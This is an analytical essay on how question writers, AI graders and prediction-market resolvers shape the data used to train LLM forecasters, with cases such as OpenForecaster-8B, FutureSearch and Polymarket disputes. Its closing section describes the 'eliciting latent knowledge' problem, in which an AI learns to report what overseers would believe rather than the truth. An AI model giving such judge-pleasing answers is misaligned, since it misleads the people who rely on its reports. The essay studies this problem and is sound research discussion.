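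During training, another language model, Qwen3-4B, judges whether an answer matches the recorded one, treating variants such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" as the same. The predictor therefore learns the probability that Qwen3-4B will accept its answer. If the judge regularly accepted vague answers, the predictor could learn to be vague. To guard against this, the researchers used a different judge, Llama-4-Scout, for testing. The two judges agreed on about 97% of answers. The researchers also checked the answers to 207 questions by hand and agreed with the judges more than 95% of the time. Errors at that rate should do little harm unless they favor one type of answer.

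The training algorithm can also bias forecasts even when the score is proper. Like Future-as-Label, OpenForecaster-8B's training takes several attempts at the same question and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward. The standard version of this algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *AlphaBet* proves that this division shifts the forecast that training favors, unless the scores vary by the same amount whichever outcome occurs. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 if it happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. With large groups of attempts, the division gives the two outcomes weights of 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Training then pushes the forecast toward 7/8.5, or about 0.82. Chandak and colleagues left the division out of OpenForecaster-8B's training.

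### The filter experiment

To find out whether the filters help, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data:

- 30,000 questions as DeepSeek-v3 wrote them. The model became worse at forecasting than it had been before training.
- 30,000 questions after the removal of leaks. The model improved.
- 10,000 questions that had passed every filter. The model reached higher accuracy and a better Brier score than with the 30,000, in a third of the training steps.

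*Curating the Future*, the 2026 version of the paper, emphasizes the harm from unfiltered questions and attributes it to giveaways that teach the model shortcuts.

The experiment is good evidence for removing leaks, but weaker evidence for the other filters. The researchers introduced them together, so the experiment can't show whether the preference for relevance helped. The fully filtered questions also came only from Forbes. The researchers scored all three models on questions that had been through the same filters, which favors a model trained on filtered questions.

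That scoring used a validation set, which is a set of questions for comparing designs before the final test. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote its 207 questions from 500 Guardian articles published in July 2025. The researchers also used these questions to choose the reward, the amount of news to retrieve and the mixture of question types. At least 67 questions, about a third, were about sport. The set is small enough that a three-point change in accuracy amounts to about six questions. One newspaper's coverage in one month therefore had considerable influence on the final design, though the researchers chose among only a few options and did not use the test set for these decisions.

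The experiment on question types resembles the one proposed earlier, in which copies of one model learn from different writers' questions. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, another on 20,000 open-ended questions made from Forbes articles, and a third on 10,000 of each. They tested all three on the Guardian questions and on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

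| Training questions | Adapted Brier score on Guardian questions (−0.009 before training) | Metaculus questions |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold only | 0.004 | Improved |
| Forbes only | 0.086 | Did not improve |
| Half of each | 0.065 | Improved |

What the model learned depended on the source of its questions, and skill learned from one source did not simply carry over to the other. But the sources differed in format as well as authorship, and the format may explain most of the result. For the final model, the researchers added 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions to OpenForesight so that the model would also handle yes-or-no questions well.

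### The hand-finished test set

For the final test, o4-mini-high wrote 1,000 questions from articles published between May and August 2025, with 200 each from Al Jazeera English, Time, the Independent, Fox News and NDTV. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model with web access, then tried to answer each question and find the date it actually resolved. The researchers dropped questions that the model usually couldn't answer and those that had resolved before May.

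The researchers finished the selection by hand, leaving 302 questions. They rejected questions that had several correct answers, asked about events that hadn't happened yet, or had answers that were already known. They also rejected questions that seemed too niche, such as one about a minor policy in a single village. This last rule excludes trivia, but it could also exclude questions that matter a great deal to a few people, such as one about a village flood warning.

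OpenForecaster-8B answered 33% of the questions correctly. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times larger, and higher accuracy than Qwen3-235B, though some other large models were more accurate. So training on OpenForesight made a small model much better at questions of this kind.

### Evidence against lasting author influence

The test questions came from different outlets than the training questions, so OpenForecaster-8B can't have done well merely by learning patterns specific to Forbes or the Hindustan Times. Its calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right, also improved on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). A model that had learned only the quirks of OpenForesight's question writer shouldn't become better calibrated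 on these.

The trained model also became less sensitive to some changes in wording. Chandak and colleagues gave it pairs of yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028 and measured the contradictions between its answers in two ways. One measure fell by a third when the two questions had the same meaning but different wording, but rose by 46% when they were opposites. Across ten such checks, the two measures fell by an average of 15% and 4% according to the detailed results, although the main text reports 44% and 19%. Training therefore made the model worse at giving a question and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1, but it didn't make the model more dependent on wording in general.

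These results rule out some kinds of author influence, but not those that the training and test questions share. The test used new journalists and a new question-writing model but the same recipe, which favored short answers, high-impact events and things that had already happened. If OpenForecaster-8B learned to accept every question's premise, this would have helped it on the test. The hand filtering made the test cleaner but added no questions about appointments or ultimatums that never happened.

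The improvement on the three benchmarks may also come more from the reward than from the questions. Damani and colleagues used essentially the same reward without any forecasting questions. They trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and tested it on six other datasets, including SimpleQA and GPQA. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the original model. If training on trivia questions can produce such an improvement, a similar one after training on OpenForesight is weak evidence of how the human choices behind OpenForesight influenced the model. The benchmark questions are also about settled facts, so they can't be used to test whether a model overestimates the chance of an event because somebody has asked about it.

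Questions that people wrote before the outcome are a more informative test. On 449 Metaculus questions from May to November 2025, OpenForecaster-8B did better than DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick, both far larger, but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B. This is the best evidence that the model can forecast on questions written by other people. But the 2,000 Metaculus questions in its training data may explain part of the result, since training on open-ended questions alone had not improved performance on Metaculus.

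An independent team has trained another forecaster, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, on OpenForesight, also starting from Qwen3-8B. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied it in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. On the OpenForesight test set, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.093. When its confidence was 93%, it was right about 70% of the time. The gap was 0.089 on questions from Sky Sports, which supplied no training articles, but 0.178 on later questions from Al Jazeera, which had also contributed to the original test set. A new outlet therefore doesn't necessarily make calibration worse. Later events or different themes may explain the larger gap.

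Sarfati and colleagues also found that the forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the news passages in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and only 26–33% when they didn't. Part of this difference is natural, because outcomes that reporters have already discussed are usually easier to predict. But the difference also suggests that the forecaster depends heavily on journalists to supply the possible answers. News coverage thus determines both which questions exist and which answers the predictor considers.

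### AlphaBet's reuse of the recipe

In October 2026, *AlphaBet* tested the OpenForesight recipe on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. The study generated 52,183 new questions about events from August 2025 to February 2026, using the Hindustan Times, the Irish Times, the Economic Times, Fox News and Mint. It kept the original reward and gave the model a fixed selection of older news passages with each question. When tested, the trained model could search a news archive itself.

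One test, Forecast-Dojo, used 230 events from Polymarket, and the other used questions from FutureX, a public forecasting benchmark. The Brier scores below are the sums of the squared errors for all possible answers, so they range from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy on Forecast-Dojo | Brier score on Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy on FutureX | Brier score on FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
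| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| After the OpenForesight recipe | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| After AlphaBet's own training | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |

The recipe slightly improved accuracy on both tests but worsened the Brier score on the Polymarket questions. The changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. *AlphaBet* suggests that the recipe helped less than its own method because the model had never practiced searching. After training on fixed passages, the model used its research tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4.

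The way the researchers converted the model's answers could also account for the worse score on Forecast-Dojo. The OpenForesight recipe teaches a model to give one answer and one probability, but the Polymarket events had about eight possible outcomes on average. The researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. If a model correctly believes that three candidates have chances of 50%, 40% and 10% but reports only the favorite, the conversion produces 50%, 25% and 25%, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. The observed score worsened by 0.034. The Brier score improved on FutureX, where the researchers did not use this conversion.

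AlphaBet's own method used 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecasts on several dates for each, and did much better on both tests. Its training questions came from the same platform as the Forecast-Dojo questions, which may have helped, though it improved on FutureX too. Its agent had also learned to search for evidence and to give a probability for every outcome. The comparison therefore can't show how much of its advantage came from who wrote the questions.

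## The FutureSearch system, in which AI agents write and resolve the questions

OpenForesight's question writer worked from articles that already contained the answers. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI agents for forecasting and web research, instead had its agents write questions about events that had not happened yet, and other agents looked up the outcomes months later. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the 1,499 questions it produced. The questions were meant for testing forecasters, but a developer could also train a predictor on them. No person wrote or routinely resolved the individual questions, so the system is a good test of whether automation keeps human preferences out.

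### From 2,500 seeds to 1,499 questions

The agents wrote the questions between 27 September and 2 October 2025.

1. The researchers collected 2,500 seeds, which are texts that suggest a subject. They took 1,800 from news articles listed by GDELT, a project that tracks world events in the press, and 200 from Media Cloud, another news collection. The other 500 were explanations of long-term revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 stock index.
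2. An agent with web search used the seeds to propose 14,073 rough questions.
3. Another agent turned each one into a full forecasting question that would resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025.
4. Separate agents graded the questions. A question had to get the top grade for quality, for clarity and for how easily an agent could resolve it.
5. Software grouped similar questions, and a language model looked for duplicates to remove.

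About 11% of the questions remained after filtering. Bosse and colleagues had also planned to drop questions as trivial if a simple forecaster gave them a probability below 2% or above 98%, but so few questions met this condition that they kept them all. This left the quality grade as the main filter for difficulty.

In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions. They disagreed on 131, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled those. In total, 436 questions resolved yes and 1,058 resolved no, and the system annulled five.

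### The 96% and 95% estimates

To check this work, FutureSearch hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The expert found three that needed annulling. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the required figures. The agents had made four errors: two wrong answers and two missed annulments.

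Bosse and colleagues estimated rates from these counts using a standard adjustment for small samples, which adds one imaginary case of each kind. The estimated share of questions that need annulling is then (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9%, and the resolver's estimated error rate is (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%. They therefore claim that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous and that the resolver is about 95% accurate.

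Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The researchers conclude that their system does better, but the evidence for this is thin. The 95% interval for their system's annulment rate is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. Their questions also had to resolve within about three months, so sources had less time to disappear or change their methods.

Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions were less favorable, rejecting 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise unlikely to resolve and calling another 16.8% trivial or uninteresting. The 96% figure therefore depends on one expert's judgment of which questions can be resolved, and it doesn't measure whether they were worth asking.

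The resolver may also miss events that happened, which would bias the labels toward no. On their own, the Gemini agents wouldn't have annulled any questions, because they tended to trust search snippets without checking the source. They wrongly resolved one question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The researchers point out that a lack of search results doesn't prove that nothing happened.

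### What people still decide

People chose the seeds, and a fifth of them were about large American companies. Most of the rest came from recent news. The largest group of finished questions, 22.5%, was about regulation and policy, and 12.6% were about the US government. Sport, which dominates prediction markets, was grouped with politics, and together they made up only 6.5%. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that news seeds favor current affairs over science and technology.

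People also wrote the prompts that define a good question, and the definition reflects the standards of one community, Metaculus. Several of the prompts begin "I am an admin at Metaculus", and four of the paper's five authors used to work there, according to FutureSearch's staff page. The prompts call for questions on which two excellent forecasters could differ by 20 percentage points and more research would be worthwhile. A person should be able to verify the answer in about ten minutes, which is close to Metaculus's limit.

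Some of the advice in the prompt affects what a question means. For example, if "war" is hard to define, the advice is to ask instead whether China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. A naval blockade alone would then count as no. The requirement that an agent can resolve the question also affects which subjects are covered. The agents struggle with search forms, interactive databases and long PDF documents, so subjects whose records exist only in such places are less likely to pass.

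The agents' prompts also set a target probability of 30% to 70% for the questions. If the right forecasts had all been in that range, even a perfect forecaster would have had an expected Brier score of at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, which means many of the questions were more predictable than the target range allows.

The agents wrote many questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always no. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, by contrast, announced technology plans usually went ahead, so predictors trained on the two sets could learn opposite expectations about announced plans.

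### Validation by model ranking

Bosse and colleagues also had five models forecast the questions. If the questions reward skill, they reasoned, then stronger models should score better.

| Forecasting model | Model that did the research | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
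| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

The models ranked in the expected order. This is good evidence that the labels are mostly sound, since ability wouldn't help much if the outcomes were random or the criteria unclear. The top three models worked from the same research, so the differences between them reflect judgment. But a set of only football questions might rank the models in the same order, so the test can't show which subjects are missing.

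Judging questions by how they rank models could also favor questions that confirm what developers already believe. Suppose the strongest models share a mistaken view about how often a certain kind of reform passes, and a weaker model does better by staying near 50%. A developer who expects the stronger models to win might think the questions that expose the mistake are bad and drop them. Bosse and colleagues ranked the models only after the question set was complete, so the ranking did not affect which questions they chose. The risk would arise if developers kept revising their prompts until the ranking matched their expectations.

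Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage, because it was both the top forecaster and the main resolver. In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding, and models generally did too well on their own tests. Wrong labels accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model that mislabels a question tends to give the same wrong answer when tested on it. The model's choice of subjects and style of wording accounted for the rest.

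An extreme example shows how much this could matter for FutureSearch. Suppose that 2% of the labels are wrong, as in the expert's sample, that every wrong label is a no that should have been a yes, and that Gemini 3 Pro gave each of these events a probability of 0.1 while GPT-5 gave it 0.3. The wrong labels would then improve Gemini's score relative to GPT-5's by 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.02 = 0.008, about half of its lead of 0.015. An error rate of 5%, which a sample of 100 can't rule out, could account for the whole lead. Real errors are unlikely to favor Gemini this consistently, but using a resolver from a different company would remove the doubt.

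A model may also have an advantage on questions that it wrote. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three leading models write texts for translation and then judge the translations. Each model ranked itself first, even though the prompt had asked for varied texts. The bias was smaller when the models only wrote the texts and independent software did the judging. Most of the tests used languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara, in which each model's writing followed its own narrow patterns. The effect should therefore be smaller for English news questions. Bosse and colleagues don't name the model that wrote their questions, so it is hard to check whether any of the five forecasters benefited.

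### Approval-trained models as question authors

Human approval might still influence the predictor indirectly when AI agents write and resolve the questions. Developers train most language models partly on human ratings, so a model may be biased toward questions that raters would like. If it then writes and grades thousands of questions, that bias influences the question distribution and therefore what a predictor learns.

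The weak point in this argument is the claim that training on ratings changes which questions a model writes, an inference that nobody seems to have tested. Most evidence of slant concerns models' answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 political issues and found that the Chinese model DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite side. The study attributes such leanings partly to training text and suggests that the developer's country also matters, so even this slant may have little to do with raters.

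There is less research on questions. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) recommends further checks for bias in surveys that models write, but doesn't provide them. Paleka and colleagues found that questions written from news tend toward things that happen. This tendency comes from the articles.

In FutureSearch's figures, all five forecasters gave the events too high a probability on average, between 0.37 and 0.42, when only 29% happened. If the question-writing agents also overestimated how likely events were, that would help explain why questions they meant to be uncertain so often resolved no. But the low share of yes resolutions isn't unique to AI-written questions, since about 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve yes.

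Even a mild preference for certain subjects could matter, because the graders reject most questions. Suppose the agents draft equal numbers of questions on two subjects, and the quality grader passes 40% of one and 30% of the other. The favored subject then makes up 57% of the questions that pass. If the clarity grader independently passes the two subjects at the same rates, that share rises to 64%. The predictor would get more practice on subjects that raters like, which is a much weaker influence than rewarding it for pleasing answers.

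A direct test would compare the questions a model writes from the same seeds before and after training on human ratings. Differences in the questions' subjects, thresholds and deadlines would show how much the ratings had changed what the model writes.

### Whether many seeds and several models dilute an author's taste

FutureSearch could reply that using thousands of seeds and several models gives any one author's taste little influence. Seeds do seem to prevent repetition. Bosse and colleagues report that models repeat themselves when asked for ideas without seeds. When GPT-5.2 compared 180 pairs of finished questions generated from seeds, each pair on the same broad topic, it judged 70% completely different and only 2% quite similar.

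Combining the work of several authors can also help. Yuan and colleagues had models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and check one another's answers, then gave more weight to the tests that agreed best with the combined result. This reduced the models' advantage on their own tests to nearly zero. But such a method cancels only the differences between authors, so a preference or blind spot they all share would remain.

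Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study from May 2026, suggests that models share a great deal. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. When n forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts helps as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

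For three models and r = 0.77, the result is about 1.2. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit however many such models one adds.)

Much of this correlation may come from the outcomes themselves, so it may be weaker evidence against dilution than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives all forecasters a large error in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters independently pick numbers at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 30% of the questions resolve yes. The forecasts have a variance of 0.04 and the outcomes 0.21, so the correlation between the errors is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84, even though the forecasts are unrelated. Spiro compares the models' correlation with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those values come from earlier research on different questions.

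*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a better measure for this purpose. It counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The overlap is substantial, and it is greater for more accurate models, which a developer would probably pick to write questions.

Models that make the same mistakes might still ask different questions. Research on open-ended writing is closer to the task of writing questions, and its results are mixed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar responses to the same prompt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the published evidence doesn't establish this, partly because any two responses to one prompt will resemble each other. It still found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about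 time, from 15 models, compared time to a river. The rest included many less common ideas, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that the responses of 23 models were more alike than people's in every language tested. The average similarity was 0.857 between responses from the same model and 0.750 between responses from different models.

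Using several models therefore adds some variety, though probably less than using the same number of independent people. Varied seeds and prompts may add more, but people choose them.

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up models' biases, which would make human-written questions less useful as an independent check. On 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, people's forecasts moved toward what the models later predicted. After Spiro accounted for movement toward the true outcome, the remaining effect was small and could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is weak evidence that forecasters picked up no bias.

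The influence may instead have run from people to models. Before ChatGPT's launch, people's average errors across five topics already correlated with the models' errors at 0.87. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but 199 of the 259 questions behind the comparison date from before the launch, so the same surprising outcomes probably explain part of the correlation. Spiro lists training on human feedback, shared data and similar designs as possible reasons why models make similar errors to one another, but does not try to separate their effects.

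### Letting a forecaster's mistakes choose the questions

Another way to limit the influence of an author's taste is to write questions about whatever the forecaster gets wrong. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoForesight, a system that does this and also trains on the outcomes. Each day its agents read 125 news sites and write questions that resolve the next day. The system saves the evidence available before each outcome, and the forecaster later trains on that evidence.

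Another component looks for patterns in the forecaster's failures and writes instructions for harder questions. For a weightlifting final, the instructions changed the question from who would win to what the winner's total would be in kilograms. The forecaster's accuracy was 60% on the original kind of question and 53% on the harder kind. Training on the harder questions gave a Brier score 1.6% better than ordinary training did.

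This makes the choice of questions depend less on what an author finds interesting, though people still chose the news sites and wrote the question templates and the first set of forecasting tips. The method works best on visible mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss overconfidence, and the reward, as they formally define it, misses it too. The reward is 1 if the forecaster's most likely answer is right and 0 otherwise, so on a yes-or-no question a correct forecast of 51% gets the same reward as one of 99%. The system also can't find a weakness on a subject that none of its questions has covered.

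## Disputed market resolutions and who decides what counts

FutureSearch's expert could find wrong labels by checking the sources, but that doesn't work when everyone agrees on the facts and disagrees about what a word means. On prediction markets, large sums have depended on whether an outfit was a suit and whether a raid was an invasion. Developers who train on market questions use the ruling as the label, so whoever decides what the word means also influences what the predictor learns.

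### How Polymarket settles a question

Polymarket leaves most of its rulings to UMA, a blockchain project whose token holders vote on disputed answers. Under Polymarket's rules, the procedure has up to three stages.

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post an equal bond and dispute the answer. If nobody does, it becomes final.
3. A first dispute starts a new round of proposals. A second dispute leads to a debate of one or two days and then a vote of UMA's token holders.

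Polymarket can also add a clarification after trading has begun. Under its rules, voters should consider the clarification, which cannot change the fundamental intent of the question. The rules also let anyone propose an answer, but OpenZeppelin, a security firm, describes a newer version of UMA's system in which administrators can limit who does so.

Few questions get as far as a vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. More than half of the disputes examined in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. Arguments about meaning therefore probably affect fewer than one proposal in 200.

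But some disputed markets are very large. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed markets with a total trading volume of $972 million, about a quarter of it in the suit market. Researchers who select questions by trading volume, as Levy and Afifi's team did, will tend to keep markets like that one.

### Zelenskyy's suit

In February 2025, a reporter at the White House asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, why he wasn't wearing a suit. He said he would wear one after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* describes the betting that followed as essentially a wager on peace. When Polymarket opened its first suit market in April, a yes contract cost about 6 cents. The guide also notes that the Ukrainian word Zelenskyy used, *kostium*, can mean a uniform or any coordinated outfit.

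The disputed market covered May 22 to June 30, 2025. According to the copy of its criteria in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, it would resolve yes if Zelenskyy was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" in that period. The criteria required the images to be authentic but did not define a suit. The resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting".

On June 24, Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and several headlines called the outfit a suit. He had worn the same clothes in Berlin on May 28, when the press paid little attention. Calvin Hamilton, a UMA community member, told other members that the criteria "ask if the media believes it is a suit", DL News reported. On that reading, the same clothes might count in June but not in May. Other traders judged the clothes themselves, arguing that the jacket was too stylized or that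 a suit needs a tie and matching pieces. Metaculus asks its moderators to consider this distinction between a source's report and the underlying fact.

Both answers were proposed and disputed before UMA's token holders voted that the answer was no. Traders who lost money complained that a few large holders had too much power, while UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put the value of all UMA tokens at $95 million, compared with $242 million of trading in the suit market. That comparison exaggerates the danger of manipulation, because trading volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. But voters can have bets on the market they are judging, a conflict of interest that Liu and colleagues treat as a central risk.

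The ruling is still defensible. If the market was really a bet on peace, "no" was the answer people cared about, since the war had not ended. But there was a strong case for "yes" under a literal reading of the criteria.

### The raid on Caracas

On January 3, 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, at his compound in Caracas and took him out of the country. The raid killed 75 people, according to Quartz. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, most of it on a contract with a January 31 deadline.

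Under the criteria in Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, the market would resolve yes if US forces began an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", again according to a consensus of credible sources. The market had defined "invade", so people argued about the definition instead. American troops had entered the country by force, which many people would call an invasion, but it was unclear whether they had intended to establish control. President Trump had said that the United States would "run" Venezuela.

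Polymarket issued a clarification that Trump's remark, made while referring to talks with the Venezuelan government, did not by itself turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion. The price of a yes fell below 5 cents, and the January contract later resolved no. The company that had written the criteria also interpreted them, and traders treated its interpretation as close to final. Polymarket had less to gain from either answer than a voter with a bet would have. Platforms of this kind usually earn fees rather than bet in their own markets, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Polymarket Refuses To Pay Bets That US Would 'Invade' Venezuela* (2026).

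The market's title is a poor guide to what its label means. A developer who saved only the title would train the predictor on the claim that the United States did not invade Venezuela by January 31, 2026. The full criteria give the label a narrower meaning that is easier to defend.

A larger dispute followed in June 2026 over a market on peace between the United States and Iran, with $345 million of trading. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that the two governments had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Interim agreements are common in diplomacy, so question writers could have expected this difficulty.

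### A ruling against the evidence

Other disputes are about whether voters followed the facts at all. One Polymarket question in March 2025, with about $7 million in trading, was whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Liu and colleagues report that no qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed resolving the question as yes. Another participant challenged the proposal, but the question still resolved as yes.

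UMA's voters can pass a wrong ruling without being corrupt. They usually agree on the truth because each expects the others to vote for it. But according to *SoK* (2025), if a few large holders visibly support a wrong answer early in a vote, smaller holders may be afraid to oppose them. At the time of that study, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and the top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. According to Dina, nine holders had half the voting power in June 2026. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that people can manipulate Polymarket's rulings.

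Liu and colleagues point out that if a vote is final, the winning answer is correct by definition. Polymarket's records therefore list "yes" as the correct answer to the mineral question, and a developer using them would have no sign that anything was wrong.

### How a ruling changes the best forecast

Suppose a predictor faces a question with a 20% chance of a clear yes, a 50% chance of a clear no and a 30% chance of a borderline outcome, such as an interim peace agreement. If the resolver rules yes in 90% of borderline cases, the probability of a recorded yes is

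0.20 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.47

If the resolver rules yes in only 10% of them, it is

0.20 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.23

The world is the same in both cases. A proper score rewards the predictor for reporting the probability of the label, so the best forecast is 0.47 with the generous resolver and 0.23 with the strict one. Reporting 0.23 with the generous resolver would raise the average Brier penalty from 0.25 to about 0.31. Training on more of that resolver's rulings would only teach the predictor the resolver's habits more precisely.

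This is an approval channel, because the label depends partly on the resolver's opinion about what a word means. It is narrower than the one in training on human ratings, where a rater can reward any probability. Here the resolver can move the best forecast only between 0.20 and 0.50, and has no effect on questions without borderline outcomes. If the resolver never sees the forecasts, they can't influence the rulings, and the predictor can only learn how the resolver tends to rule.

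A predictor can learn this only if rulings follow some pattern. Wen and colleagues gave five language models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and had them apply the official rules, using only information from before the final decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the recorded answer in 232 cases, or 89.6%, and the worst in 71.4%. This suggests that most rulings by UMA's voters follow from the rules and public evidence. But the test probably included many easy disputes over early proposals, and models with web access may have found the outcome. Wen and colleagues also don't report how often always answering no would have matched the recorded answer.

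### Random errors and clamping

Some wrong labels come from mistakes rather than the resolver's views. A program may misread a page, or a voter may press the wrong button. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for one automated resolver, and FutureSearch estimated an error rate of about 5% for its own. If errors are equally likely to flip a yes or a no, they pull the best forecast toward 50%.

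Let n be the chance that an error reverses the label, and p the true probability of the event. The probability of a recorded yes is then

n + (1 − 2n)p

If 5% of labels are reversed, an event with a true probability of 0.1% has a 5.1% chance of being recorded as a yes. A forecaster who reports 0.1% will do very badly under the logarithmic score whenever a no is recorded as a yes.

Paleka and colleagues worked out how much a forecaster gains from caution in this situation. They assumed that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that every label has the same chance n of being reversed. Their cautious forecaster clamps its forecasts, which means raising any forecast below a floor t up to t and lowering any forecast above 1 − t down to 1 − t. With the logarithmic score written as a penalty, so that lower is better, the average is

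1/2 + n − t(1 + 2n) − log(1 − t)

This is lowest at

t = 2n/(1 + 2n)

For n = 0.05, the floor is about 0.09, so the forecaster stays between 9% and 91%. Clamping forecasts to this range lowers the average penalty from 0.550 to 0.545. This is a crude correction, and reporting n + (1 − 2n)p instead would lower the penalty to 0.543. Paleka and colleagues conclude that label noise stops the logarithmic score from being strictly proper. That is true if the target is the event, but the score is still proper for the recorded label, which is why adjusting for the noise lowers the penalty.

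The gain is small on average, but the distortion is large for rare events. If the predictor learned to assign 5% to every near-impossible disaster, its forecasts would be of little use to disaster planners.

Random errors in resolution are easier to correct for than a resolver's consistent bias. If a developer knows that 5% of labels are flipped at random and the predictor reports 0.23, the event's probability is (0.23 − 0.05)/0.9, or 0.20. No such formula works when a predictor has learned a resolver's habits. A forecast of 0.47 could then mean a 47% chance of a clear yes, or a 20% chance of a clear yes plus a 30% chance of a borderline case that this resolver would count as yes 90% of the time. To tell which, a developer would have to know which outcomes are borderline, and the labels don't include that information.

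### Predicting the judge instead of the event

AI safety researchers call a more general form of this difficulty "eliciting latent knowledge." The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the problem in 2021. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but if it learned to answer questions from human labels, it may have learned to say what a person watching the camera would believe. Those answers match the honest ones whenever the camera can be trusted, so the training data may not favor honesty.

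A predictor can likewise learn to forecast events or to forecast rulings. The two agree on a football score, but when they differ, outcome-based training favors forecasting the ruling, because the labels record the ruling. In that respect, the predictor's situation is worse than that of the AI in the vault, where both ways of answering may fit the data equally well.

In most other respects it is milder. Resolvers usually have more information than the predictor had, because they rule after the event. In the suit and Venezuela disputes, nobody hid anything, and a reader who knew the criteria could understand what the forecast meant.

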